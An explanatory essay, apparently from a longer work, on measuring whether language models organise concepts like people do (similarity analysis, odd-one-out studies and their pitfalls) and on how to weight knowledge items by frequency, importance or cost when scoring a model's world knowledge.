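We can compare Cynthia with a language model without knowing any right answers. We could ask both whether a canary is more like a crow or a lemon, then ask the same kind of question about many other things. Their answers would show their similarity structures, meaning which things each treats as more alike than others. If the two structures match, Cynthia and the model organise those things in the same way, however many facts each has learned about them.

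### Four concepts and six pairs

The usual method is representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists introduced in 2008. Nobody can say which artificial neuron in a computer model corresponds to which cell in a brain, so there is no way to compare their activity one by one. But we can compare patterns within each system. *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* gives the example that seeing a robin may produce brain activity more like the activity for a sparrow than the activity for a penguin. We can then check whether the same is true of the computer model. The method also works with people's and models' stated judgements, and has three steps:

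1. Choose some things.
2. Measure how similar each pair of them is in each system.
3. Calculate how closely the two tables of similarities correlate.

Suppose we choose a lemon, a blackberry, a canary and a crow, which make six pairs. Cynthia and a model rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10:

| Pair | Cynthia | Model | Cynthia's rank | Model's rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
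| Canary, crow | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lemon, blackberry | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lemon, canary | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Blackberry, crow | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Blackberry, canary | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lemon, crow | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Researchers often correlate the ranks instead of the ratings, because two raters can agree about the order of the pairs but space their ratings differently. If n is the number of pairs and d is the difference in rank for each pair, the rank correlation is

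1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (6 × 35) ≈ 0.77.

It would be 1 if both had put the pairs in the same order and −1 if their orders were opposite. Here both group the two birds together and the two fruits together. The model puts the lemon and the canary further apart than Cynthia does, perhaps because she took into account that both are yellow.

### The odd one out

Anyone using a rating scale has to decide what counts as a 7. The odd-one-out task avoids this by having people pick which of three things is least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo is treating the suit and the car as the most similar pair.

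The third object also affects how people compare the other two. Given a lemon, a canary and a crow, someone who picks the lemon as the odd one out is grouping by kind, and someone who picks the crow is grouping by colour. One choice reveals little, but over many triplets we can measure how similar two objects are by how often people keep them together.

Researchers then look for a small number of dimensions that could explain the choices. They give each object a score of zero or more on every dimension. To get the similarity of two objects, they multiply the objects' scores on each dimension and add up the results. These made-up scores show how it works:

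| Object | Fruit | Bird | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Crow | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The canary and the crow have a similarity of 2, the lemon and the canary 1, and the lemon and the crow 0. The chance that a pair stays together is proportional to e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its similarity, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The probability that the lemon is the odd one out is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 67%. Deleting the "yellow" column raises this to 79%, so a system that ignored colour would make noticeably different choices.

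In practice, nobody knows the scores or the dimensions beforehand. A program starts with random scores and adjusts them to predict the recorded choices as well as possible while keeping most scores at or near zero. People then look at the objects that score highest on each dimension and name the dimension accordingly, such as "animal-related".

### What models leave out when they compare objects

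*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the 1,854 picturable objects in THINGS. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and 12,340 people had judged 4.7 million of them, or 0.44%. The researchers gave the same triplets to two models. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, as the people had, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received names and short descriptions.

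| | People | Gemini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted from the dimensions | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Best possible prediction | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Dimensions that strongly correlate with a human one | – | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |

Guessing would predict a third of the choices correctly. Even a perfect method would get many wrong, because answers to the same triplet vary. The first row concerns each system's own choices, so it shows that the models' choices followed a pattern, but not that people's choices follow the same one. The last row compares the models with people, and many of the dimensions match, including those for animals, food and vehicles.

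The number of dimensions is partly a choice, so 31 out of 66 can't be read as a coverage score of 47%. Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model because earlier researchers had used 66 for people. The models also had separate dimensions for things like vegetables, which people's choices grouped under food even though people know what a vegetable is. The counts also depend on the threshold. The 31 and 42 are the numbers of dimensions that correlated with a human one above 0.4. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.2, they counted 38 dimensions that all three systems shared.

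People had dimensions for white, red and black, but neither model had any for specific colours. A model can still know an object's colour without using it to decide what the object resembles. GPT-3, an earlier model, could name the typical colour of most objects when researchers asked. GPT-3.5 also worked from descriptions, whereas people could see the colours in pictures. Du and colleagues found that its choices were closer to people's when it read descriptions of the actual photographs.

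For *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales were general, such as how exciting something is or how easy it is to imagine. Six concerned senses, such as smell, and five concerned movements of body parts, such as the hands.

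For each group of scales, a word's ratings form a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the words are. Combining scales captures differences that a single scale misses. Pasta and roses might both score highly for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles than to roses once taste and appearance are included.

The OpenAI models' tables correlated with individual people's tables almost as well for the senses as for the general scales (about 0.02 lower), but less well for movement (about 0.21 lower). The Google models did worse on both, by about 0.24 for the senses and 0.22 for movement.

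Xu and colleagues also tested, scale by scale, whether a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. They found no sign that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 was the model in all six of those on the senses and movement.

Their explanation is that some of what people know about a flower comes from smelling and touching it. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales connected with vision. This suggests that training on images helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too. The task may also measure something other than the model's own concept of a flower. For example, the instructions for the excitement scale asked how arousing "human beings think each word is", so a model could do well by predicting what people would say.

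Later work suggests that the difference extends beyond those four models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 models to repeat two experiments in which people had listed the properties of concepts. It reports a large and consistent gap between people and models in how they connect abstract concepts to experience. But it also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life in the internal activity of two Gemma 3 models. These models may therefore contain information that doesn't appear in the properties they list.

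### Does a model have just one similarity structure?

If Cynthia groups crocodiles with lizards when she rates pairs, we would expect her to do so when she picks the odd one out. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether people and models are consistent in this way. They took 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians and measured their similarities with three tasks:

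- listing properties, such as "has claws", and checking which things have them
- choosing which of two things is more like a third
- rating all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

The properties came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, and the other answers came from online workers in the United States. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in one task's similarities another task could account for. They then gave the tasks to GPT-3:

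| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Properties and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Properties and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The human similarity structure held up when the task, language and country changed. GPT-3's structure depended much more on how the researchers asked, and so did how closely it matched the human one. GPT-3's property lists accounted for 89% of the variation in the human property lists, but its ratings accounted for only 51% of the variation in the human ratings.

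Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may lack a stable core of concepts behind its answers, but it could have had one and been bad at using a seven-point scale. Averaging ten people's ratings would also have removed some of their individual mistakes. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally agreed with people more when asked for a rating and a short justification. Even then, the models' individual ratings matched people's much better than their similarity structures did.

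Researchers can also calculate similarities from a model's internal activity, and these may differ from the ones in its answers. Du and colleagues found that the two sets correlated at only 0.38 in Qwen2-VL, a small Alibaba model that handles images. The similarities from its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, and those from its internal activity at 0.42. A reported correlation with people is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how the model's similarities were measured.

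### Do more capable models match people better?

Newer models match people better in some studies. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models with 20 people who rated 766 words on ten dimensions. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did. Model size explained about 16% of the variation in how well the models matched people.

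In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third. Larger models matched people better on average, but size had no clear effect once the researchers controlled for other differences between the models. Training a model to follow instructions made the most difference. Training on images didn't help, even though the people had judged photographs.

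They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on ordinary benchmarks. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the text it appears in, also matched people notably well. FastText can't answer a question or predict what happens to a dropped glass. GPT-5.4 knows far more about the world, so how closely a system matches people can't be a measure of how much it knows.

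More knowledge could lower the score. Most people would group a salamander with lizards, because they look alike. A zoologist might group it with toads, since both are amphibians, and their answers would then match the average person's less closely. I don't know whether anything like this explains GPT-5.4's result.

### Easy lists and accidental matches

The objects in these comparisons still come from a list, and the choice of list can make a match much easier. Suppose someone rates the similarity of every pair among the 30 tools and reptiles. Their ratings average 5 for two things of the same kind and 2 for a tool and a reptile, and typically vary by about one point around those averages. A program that could only separate tools from reptiles, and couldn't distinguish a hammer from a vacuum cleaner, would give every pair one of two ratings. Those ratings would still correlate with the person's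 at about 0.83.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) show in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that two different systems can match by accident. They imagined objects with two measurable features and built two systems to compare them. One system treats objects as alike when their measurements are close, and the other when their measurements are in the same proportion. Only the second would treat a postcard and a poster of the same shape as alike. The two systems produced highly correlated similarity tables for a set of birds and bicycles, but hardly correlated tables for dogs and aeroplanes.

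That example was artificial, but Dujmović and colleagues also ran tests with real brain recordings. They argue that misleading matches are likely in practice because the objects in common test collections fall into nested categories. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the inputs can also make networks seem alike, even networks with random settings, because similar pictures tend to produce similar activity in each.

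Researchers can deal with this by subtracting the effect of the inputs, or by comparing objects within a category, such as hammers with saws. They can also treat the objects as a random sample, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides methods for generalising from a sample to the population it came from. Studdiford and colleagues checked that their 128 objects gave nearly the same results as all 1,854, so we can be fairly confident about THINGS as a whole. But THINGS is not a random sample of everything people have concepts of. Its makers removed the moon, fathers and music, so we can't learn from the results how people or models organise those.

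### Alike in what respect?

Nelson Goodman objected that there is no single answer to how alike two things are. At an airport, he wrote, a spectator may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. They could all know the same facts about the luggage and still disagree about which two suitcases are most alike.

The four concepts show how much this can affect a score. Suppose Omar gives a pair 1 if both things are the same kind and 0 otherwise, while Lucia does the same for colour. Omar gives a 1 to canary and crow and to lemon and blackberry, while Lucia gives a 1 to canary and lemon and to crow and blackberry. Their tables correlate at −0.5, even though they agree about every object's kind and colour.

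One reply is to specify the respect in which things are compared, as Xu and colleagues did with smell and movement. This makes the comparison clear, but someone then has to list the respects. The odd-one-out task is another option, because each new third object brings out a different respect and the results average over all of them. That average depends on which objects are included. If many of them are foods, people will often be comparing foods with each other, so differences between foods will count for more.

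The psychologist Amos Tversky found another problem. In 1977 he reported that people judged North Korea to be more like China than China was like North Korea. A table with one number for each pair can't record this. He proposed that people compare features, and a simple version of his formula is

similarity of A to B = shared features − a × (features only A has) − b × (features only B has).

If people focus on the thing they are asking about, a is larger than b. Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and someone can think of five features that North Korea and China share, two that only North Korea has and ten that only China has. North Korea's similarity to China is then 5 − 1.6 − 2 = 1.4, while China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 8 − 0.4 = −3.4.

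This problem is easier to fix than Goodman's. Researchers could ask about each pair in both directions and compare tables of 12 numbers instead of six. Tversky's formula also shows that similarity can be defined precisely even though it depends on context. But to use the formula, we would need to know which features a person has in mind and how much each one counts, which brings back the problem of listing what they know.

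### The mirror-image kitchen

Even a perfect match is compatible with being wrong about everything that the similarities leave out. Suppose four things stand in a row on Cynthia's kitchen counter, and a model has learned their positions the wrong way round:

| Object | Actual distance from the left end | Distance according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0 cm | 110 cm |
| Toaster | 30 cm | 80 cm |
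| Bread bin | 50 cm | 60 cm |
| Sink | 110 cm | 0 cm |

If we measure similarity by how close together the objects are, the two tables are identical, so their correlation is 1. The kettle and the toaster are 30 cm apart in both, the toaster and the sink are 80 cm apart in both, and the other four distances also match. But Cynthia believes the kettle is to the left of the toaster, and the model has it on the right. The left-right order is reversed for the other five pairs too.

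A model that swapped left and right everywhere could keep every similarity of this kind and still get every claim about left and right wrong. The same could happen with any two opposites if the table records only how far apart things are. For example, a model could represent the temperature differences between a freezer, a fridge and an oven correctly but rank the oven as the coldest.

The obvious reply is to add a fifth object that would reveal the swap, such as the left end of the counter. Cynthia has the kettle right next to it, and the model has the kettle 110 cm away. With ten pairs instead of six, the correlation falls from 1 to about −0.1. A real model would also have learned many facts that connect left and right to other things, such as which hand most people write with, so a perfect and undetected swap is very unlikely. But a researcher has to think of adding the left end of the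 counter, and one who does could simply ask the model whether the kettle is to the left of the toaster.

The opposite can happen too, when two systems give the same answers but have very different internal structures. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes two small networks that both detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. We can think of the inputs as two switches that control a hallway light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. One network keeps track of whether at least one switch is up and whether both are. The other keeps track of whether only the left one is up and whether only the right one is. The table shows how many of these internal facts differ between each pair of situations:

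| Situations compared | One network | Other network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither up, only left up | 1 | 1 |
| Neither up, only right up | 1 | 1 |
| Neither up, both up | 2 | 0 |
| Only left up, only right up | 0 | 2 |
| Only left up, both up | 1 | 1 |
| Only right up, both up | 1 | 1 |

Both networks are always right about the light, but these two tables correlate at −1. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) reports a related effect in networks trained on images. When the inputs have certain symmetries, many internal arrangements work equally well but produce different tables. A poor match between a brain and a model therefore doesn't show that their expectations differ. This is a good reason to compare stated judgements instead of internal activity when testing whether a model's expectations match Cynthia's.

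### What a high match supports

The comparisons are still useful despite these problems. A high match across varied objects, including objects within the same category, is good evidence that people and a model organise those objects similarly. This can help us predict how the model will apply new information. If Cynthia hears that canaries are catching an infection, she will probably worry about crows before lemons. A model that groups the birds as she does may draw the same conclusion. Studdiford and colleagues cite research in which models with a more humanlike similarity structure learned better from a few examples and made more humanlike mistakes.

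But a match of 0.77 doesn't mean a model has 77% of Cynthia's understanding of lemons, blackberries, canaries and crows, because a correlation isn't a share of anything we could list. The correlation would be 0.84 if we used her ratings and the model's instead of their ranks. Two toddlers who could only tell animals from food would match each other perfectly on the same four things, even if neither knew that a crow can fly.

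## Weighting items by frequency, importance or use

Knowing that a crow can fly seems to matter more than knowing how many tail feathers it has. A coverage score can reflect this by giving important items more weight. If those items carried nearly all the weight, leaving millions of unimportant ones off the list might hardly matter.

But the choice of weights can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a model has 95% of the listed items about everyday physics, 80% of those about social life and 20% of the rare facts. If we give these groups 80%, 15% and 5% of the weight, the model's score is

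0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 89.

With equal weights it is 65%. If every item counts the same, and rare facts make up 80% of the list, it is about 34%. The table adds a second model, which has 70%, 80% and 60% of the three groups:

| Weights (physics, social life, rare facts) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 15, 5 | 89% | 71% |
| Equal | 65% | 70% |
| 10, 10, 80 | 34% | 63% |

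Changing the weights moves the first model's score by 55 points, but the two models are never more than 30 points apart. The first model scores higher than the second with the first set of weights and lower with the other two.

A weighted average falls between a model's lowest and highest scores, so the choice of weights matters little when those scores are close, such as 95%, 93% and 96%. When they are further apart, we could report each score separately. Bean and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks that measure something with several parts, which were 61.2% of those they reviewed. Separate scores avoid the need to choose weights, but they don't give a single coverage figure.

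### How often an item comes up

One option is to weight items by how often people need or mention them. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models on about 18,000 questions about well-known and obscure things. For films, the researchers ranked the titles in IMDb by popularity, based on users' votes, and split them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The top group had 767 titles, the middle 4,113 and the bottom more than 7.5 million. They grouped people who work in film in a similar way.

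They then asked equal numbers of questions about each group. GPT-4, the best model overall, got 59.3% of the film questions right for the top group, 55.0% for the middle and 10.9% for the bottom. The plain average, 41.7%, is roughly the accuracy someone would see if they asked about films in proportion to their popularity. Weighting each group by its number of titles gives about 11%, which is roughly the accuracy they would see if they picked titles from the database at random.

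Votes are only a stand-in for how often people need to know something. Sun and colleagues point out that the companies behind the main search engines and language models don't publish what their users ask. Counting mentions in text would be worse for everyday knowledge, since people write about murder more often than about breathing.

The gap between famous and obscure facts also depends on how we test for an item. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared facts from the most visited and least visited fifths of a set of Wikipedia pages. They first checked whether a model could supply a fact after reading the passage that led up to it, which they treat as evidence that the model has stored the fact. They then asked about the stored facts without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3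 Pro:

| Test | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the fact after reading the passage | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalls a stored fact without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalls a stored fact after reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

The weights can change the combined score for these two groups by at most five points if supplying the fact after the passage is enough, and by up to 21 points if the model has to recall stored facts without reasoning.

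Giordano and Razniewski also found a fairly small effect when they asked GPT-5.4 for everything it knew about a subject. Its answers included 24% of the collected facts about obscure subjects, 29% for the middle group and 39% for well-known ones. Weighting the three groups equally gives about 30%, and weighting them by their number of subjects gives 26%. But they had excluded subjects with very short Wikipedia articles or few recorded facts, so their obscure subjects were less obscure than most of the films.

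Weighting items by frequency undervalues knowledge needed in emergencies. Suppose Cynthia heats milk twice a month, and a pan of oil catches fire in her kitchen once in 50 years. If items are weighted by how often they come up, knowing that milk boils over counts 1,200 times as much as knowing not to throw water on burning oil.

### Who decides what is important?

We could instead ask people to judge what is important. In 1987 the American literary scholar E. D. Hirsch published *Cultural Literacy*, which included a list of nearly 5,000 things that he said literate Americans know. The list includes 1776, acid rain and Johann Sebastian Bach (Education Week, 1987). In effect, Hirsch gave every item on the list a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero.

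Hirsch drew up the list with a historian and a physicist. According to Education Week's *What Literate Americans Know* (1987), each took main responsibility for his own field, using sources such as indexes, reference books and magazines. To check the list, Hirsch mailed a multiple-choice test to 600 lawyers, on the assumption that lawyers are literate. *Hirsch Defends Cultural-Literacy List* (Olson, 1987) reports that more than 300 replied, with an average score of 92 out of 100.

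This is reasonable evidence that educated Americans knew most of what was on the list, although the lawyers who replied may have been the ones who found the test easy. The result couldn't show that the list was complete, because the same lawyers might have scored 92 on a test of 5,000 things that Hirsch had left out.

The list also mixed what people knew with what Hirsch wanted them to know. In the Los Angeles Times' *Professor's List Rounds Out the Well-Rounded*, he explains that literate people tend to know the terms from the humanities and social sciences, while the terms from the natural sciences are ones they should know. His physicist colleague, James Trefil, had noticed that he always had to define "proton" in a general magazine, whereas a political scientist could mention the United States Senate without explaining it. A total for what people already understand should exclude science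 terms that most people don't know, though those terms may belong in a curriculum.

The list soon became part of a political fight. The Chicago Tribune's *ARE WE A NATION OF CULTURAL ILLITERATES?* (1987) reported that an endorsement made Hirsch's ideas more credible but also led some liberals to attack him. Slate (2013) blames the timing, because the book came out during the culture wars of the Reagan years and opponents cast Hirsch as a conservative. Any list of what "every American needs to know" has to favour some people's culture over others', though the timing may explain how fierce the argument was. Setting the weights by vote would not solve this problem, because it would only replace the professors' judgement with the majority's.

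Hirsch's best defence is that his list had a purpose. The Core Knowledge Foundation, which he founded, describes the list as the background knowledge needed to read a publication like the New York Times. We could test that description by checking which names and phrases the newspaper's articles leave unexplained, but the result would apply only to readers of that kind of newspaper.

The AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed also relies on judgement. General knowledge gets 10% of the total, and common sense, one of its five equal parts, gets 2%. A model with no common sense could in theory score 98%, though it would also fail many of the other tests because the abilities depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% overall with no ability to store long-term memories, and recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

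Hendrycks and colleagues took their abilities from an established theory of human intelligence. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, this fixes the list of abilities but leaves the weights to the designers. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor skills, because research on embodied cognition treats the body as central to thought. It also reports an equally weighted alternative as a check. Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills.

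### What depends on what

Another option is to weight a belief by how many other beliefs depend on it. If Cynthia stopped believing that fridges are cold, she would no longer know why milk keeps longer in one or where to put the leftovers. If Omar forgot that the bins go out on Thursday, few of his other beliefs would change. These weights would also reduce the credit for trivial truths, such as Treanor's example of the distance between two grains of sand.

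Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes something similar for the ten abilities in the AGI score. He distinguishes several ways an ability can be central. Storing memories is central because people need it to build up knowledge. Reasoning is central because mathematics, reading and planning would all suffer if it got worse. An ability can also be central because it makes the others more reliable, as good retrieval does by reducing made-up answers.

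To measure these effects directly, researchers would have to weaken one ability at a time and see what happened to the others, which would be unethical in people. Reynolds therefore suggests basing the weights mostly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in human test results, and partly on judgement about which abilities the others need. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

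With those weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to about 64%. This is odd because one of Reynolds's main complaints is that equal weights are too lenient on models that can't store memories. GPT-5 scored zero on that ability, but his example gives it a weight of only 7%, so the zero lowers GPT-5's score less than it does under equal weights. The human test results show which abilities tend to go together in people, not which abilities depend on others. Reynolds acknowledges this limitation and presents the weights only as a starting point.

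An average also can't show that one missing ability ruins the rest, because a zero lowers it by at most that ability's weight. Multiplying the scores penalises low ones more heavily. Fourati multiplied GPT-5's ten scores, took the tenth root and got 16%. The zero for memory storage would have made the whole score zero, so he replaced it with a millionth of full marks. With 1% instead, he would have got about 39%.

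Dependence is harder to measure for beliefs than for abilities. To count how many other beliefs depend on Cynthia's belief that there are four beers in her fridge, we would need an endless list of beliefs. The links in a knowledge graph are finite. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how often models make things up, estimates how well known a thing is from its number of neighbours in a graph, its page views and other statistics. But using those links to measure dependence might give more weight to an actor with 200 film credits than to fire.

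### What a gap costs

Use weights depend on how much harm a gap does when someone makes a decision. A simple version multiplies how often a decision depends on an item by the cost of getting it wrong. If boiled-over milk costs Cynthia €1 and a kitchen fire costs €20,000, the milk item gets a weight of €24 a year and the fire item €400. The fire item then counts about 17 times as much as the milk item, whereas by frequency alone the milk item would count 1,200 times as much as the fire item.

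Reinforcement learning has an exact version of this idea. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some programs also learn a model of their surroundings so that they can plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a program with limited capacity should model only what affects its plans. Their definition uses policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and functions that score how good each situation is. Given a policy and a function, a model produces a new score for each situation:

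new score = expected immediate reward + γ × expected score of the next situation

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they always produce the same new scores. A program that plans using only those scores will make the same choices with either model, however much the models differ in other ways.

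Suppose the phone rings while Cynthia has milk on a hot stove. She can leave the pan, or take it off the heat and start again later, which would cost her 12 minutes. These are the possible results of leaving it:

| Result | Actual chance | Chance according to a model | Cleaning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk spills to the left | 50% | 10% | 10 minutes |
| Milk spills to the right | 30% | 70% | 10 minutes |
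| No spill | 20% | 20% | None |

Leaving the pan loses Cynthia eight minutes on average by either set of chances, so the model's advice to answer the phone is right despite its mistake about where the milk goes. Now suppose a cookbook lies to the left of the stove, and a spill on that side loses her 30 minutes. The true average loss from leaving the pan rises to 18 minutes, so she should take it off the heat. The model's estimate is only ten minutes, and its advice is still to leave the pan.

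A model's errors therefore matter only for particular tasks, and someone has to say which tasks count. Grimm and colleagues show that as we add policies and functions, fewer models remain equivalent to the real world, until only a perfect model is left. A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), compares models only by the long-run reward they predict for each policy. Many imperfect models match the real world on this measure even when the comparison includes every policy, and planning with any of them still leads to the best choices. But that guarantee fails if the comparison leaves out just one policy and that policy is the only best one.

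A few varied tasks might still stand in for all the others if we could list the situations people face. In a world with ten situations and three actions, where the rewards are already known, the 2020 results imply that three policies and ten functions can be enough to rule out every imperfect model. But nobody has a list of the situations in which people use their understanding of the world, which range from comforting a friend to deciding whether a ladder is safe. Weighting items by use therefore requires a second inventory, of tasks, which doesn't exist either. We would also have to decide whether making breakfast is one task or ten, and how to compare errors that lead to extra cleaning with errors that hurt a friend.

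Even for a single task, an item's weight may depend on which other items the model has. Cynthia can smother a small pan fire with a lid or a fire blanket. If the model advising her knows about one, it loses little by not knowing about the other, but if it knows about neither, her kitchen could burn down. The coverage formula adds up fixed weights, so it can't account for this.

### When the missing items don't matter

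Weighting solves the problem of missing items if we know that together they carry little weight. Suppose the items on a list carry 98% of the total weight, and a model knows items carrying 95% of that 98%. Its coverage is then between 93.1% and 95.1%, whatever it knows about the rest. This would be true even if the list contained only a thousandth of all the items.

We can sometimes know how often a model will answer correctly on a limited task if we have a record of past use. Suppose a restaurant has logged 10,000 phone calls, each with one question, and 200 of the questions came up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next caller will ask something new is about 2%. If callers keep asking the same kinds of question, the restaurant can test a model on a random sample of the log and be fairly confident about how often it will answer correctly.

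The restaurant can't be as confident about the cost of the mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer normally costs €5, but one in 100 of the new questions is about a severe allergy, and a wrong answer to that costs €50,000. The new questions then carry about two thirds of the total weight, although they make up only 2% of calls. A model that scores 95% on the log, weighted by cost, could score between 31% and 98% on all calls. The restaurant knows in advance which subjects are dangerous, so it can have a person answer every question about allergies.

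No such log exists for a whole human world model. Chatbot companies have records of what people ask, but few people ask whether a dropped glass will break, however often they rely on knowing it. We also can't assume that the missing items are unimportant as a group just because each of them is. Hardly anyone has heard of most of the 7.5 million films in the bottom group in *Head-to-Tail*, yet that group accounts for a third of the total popularity.
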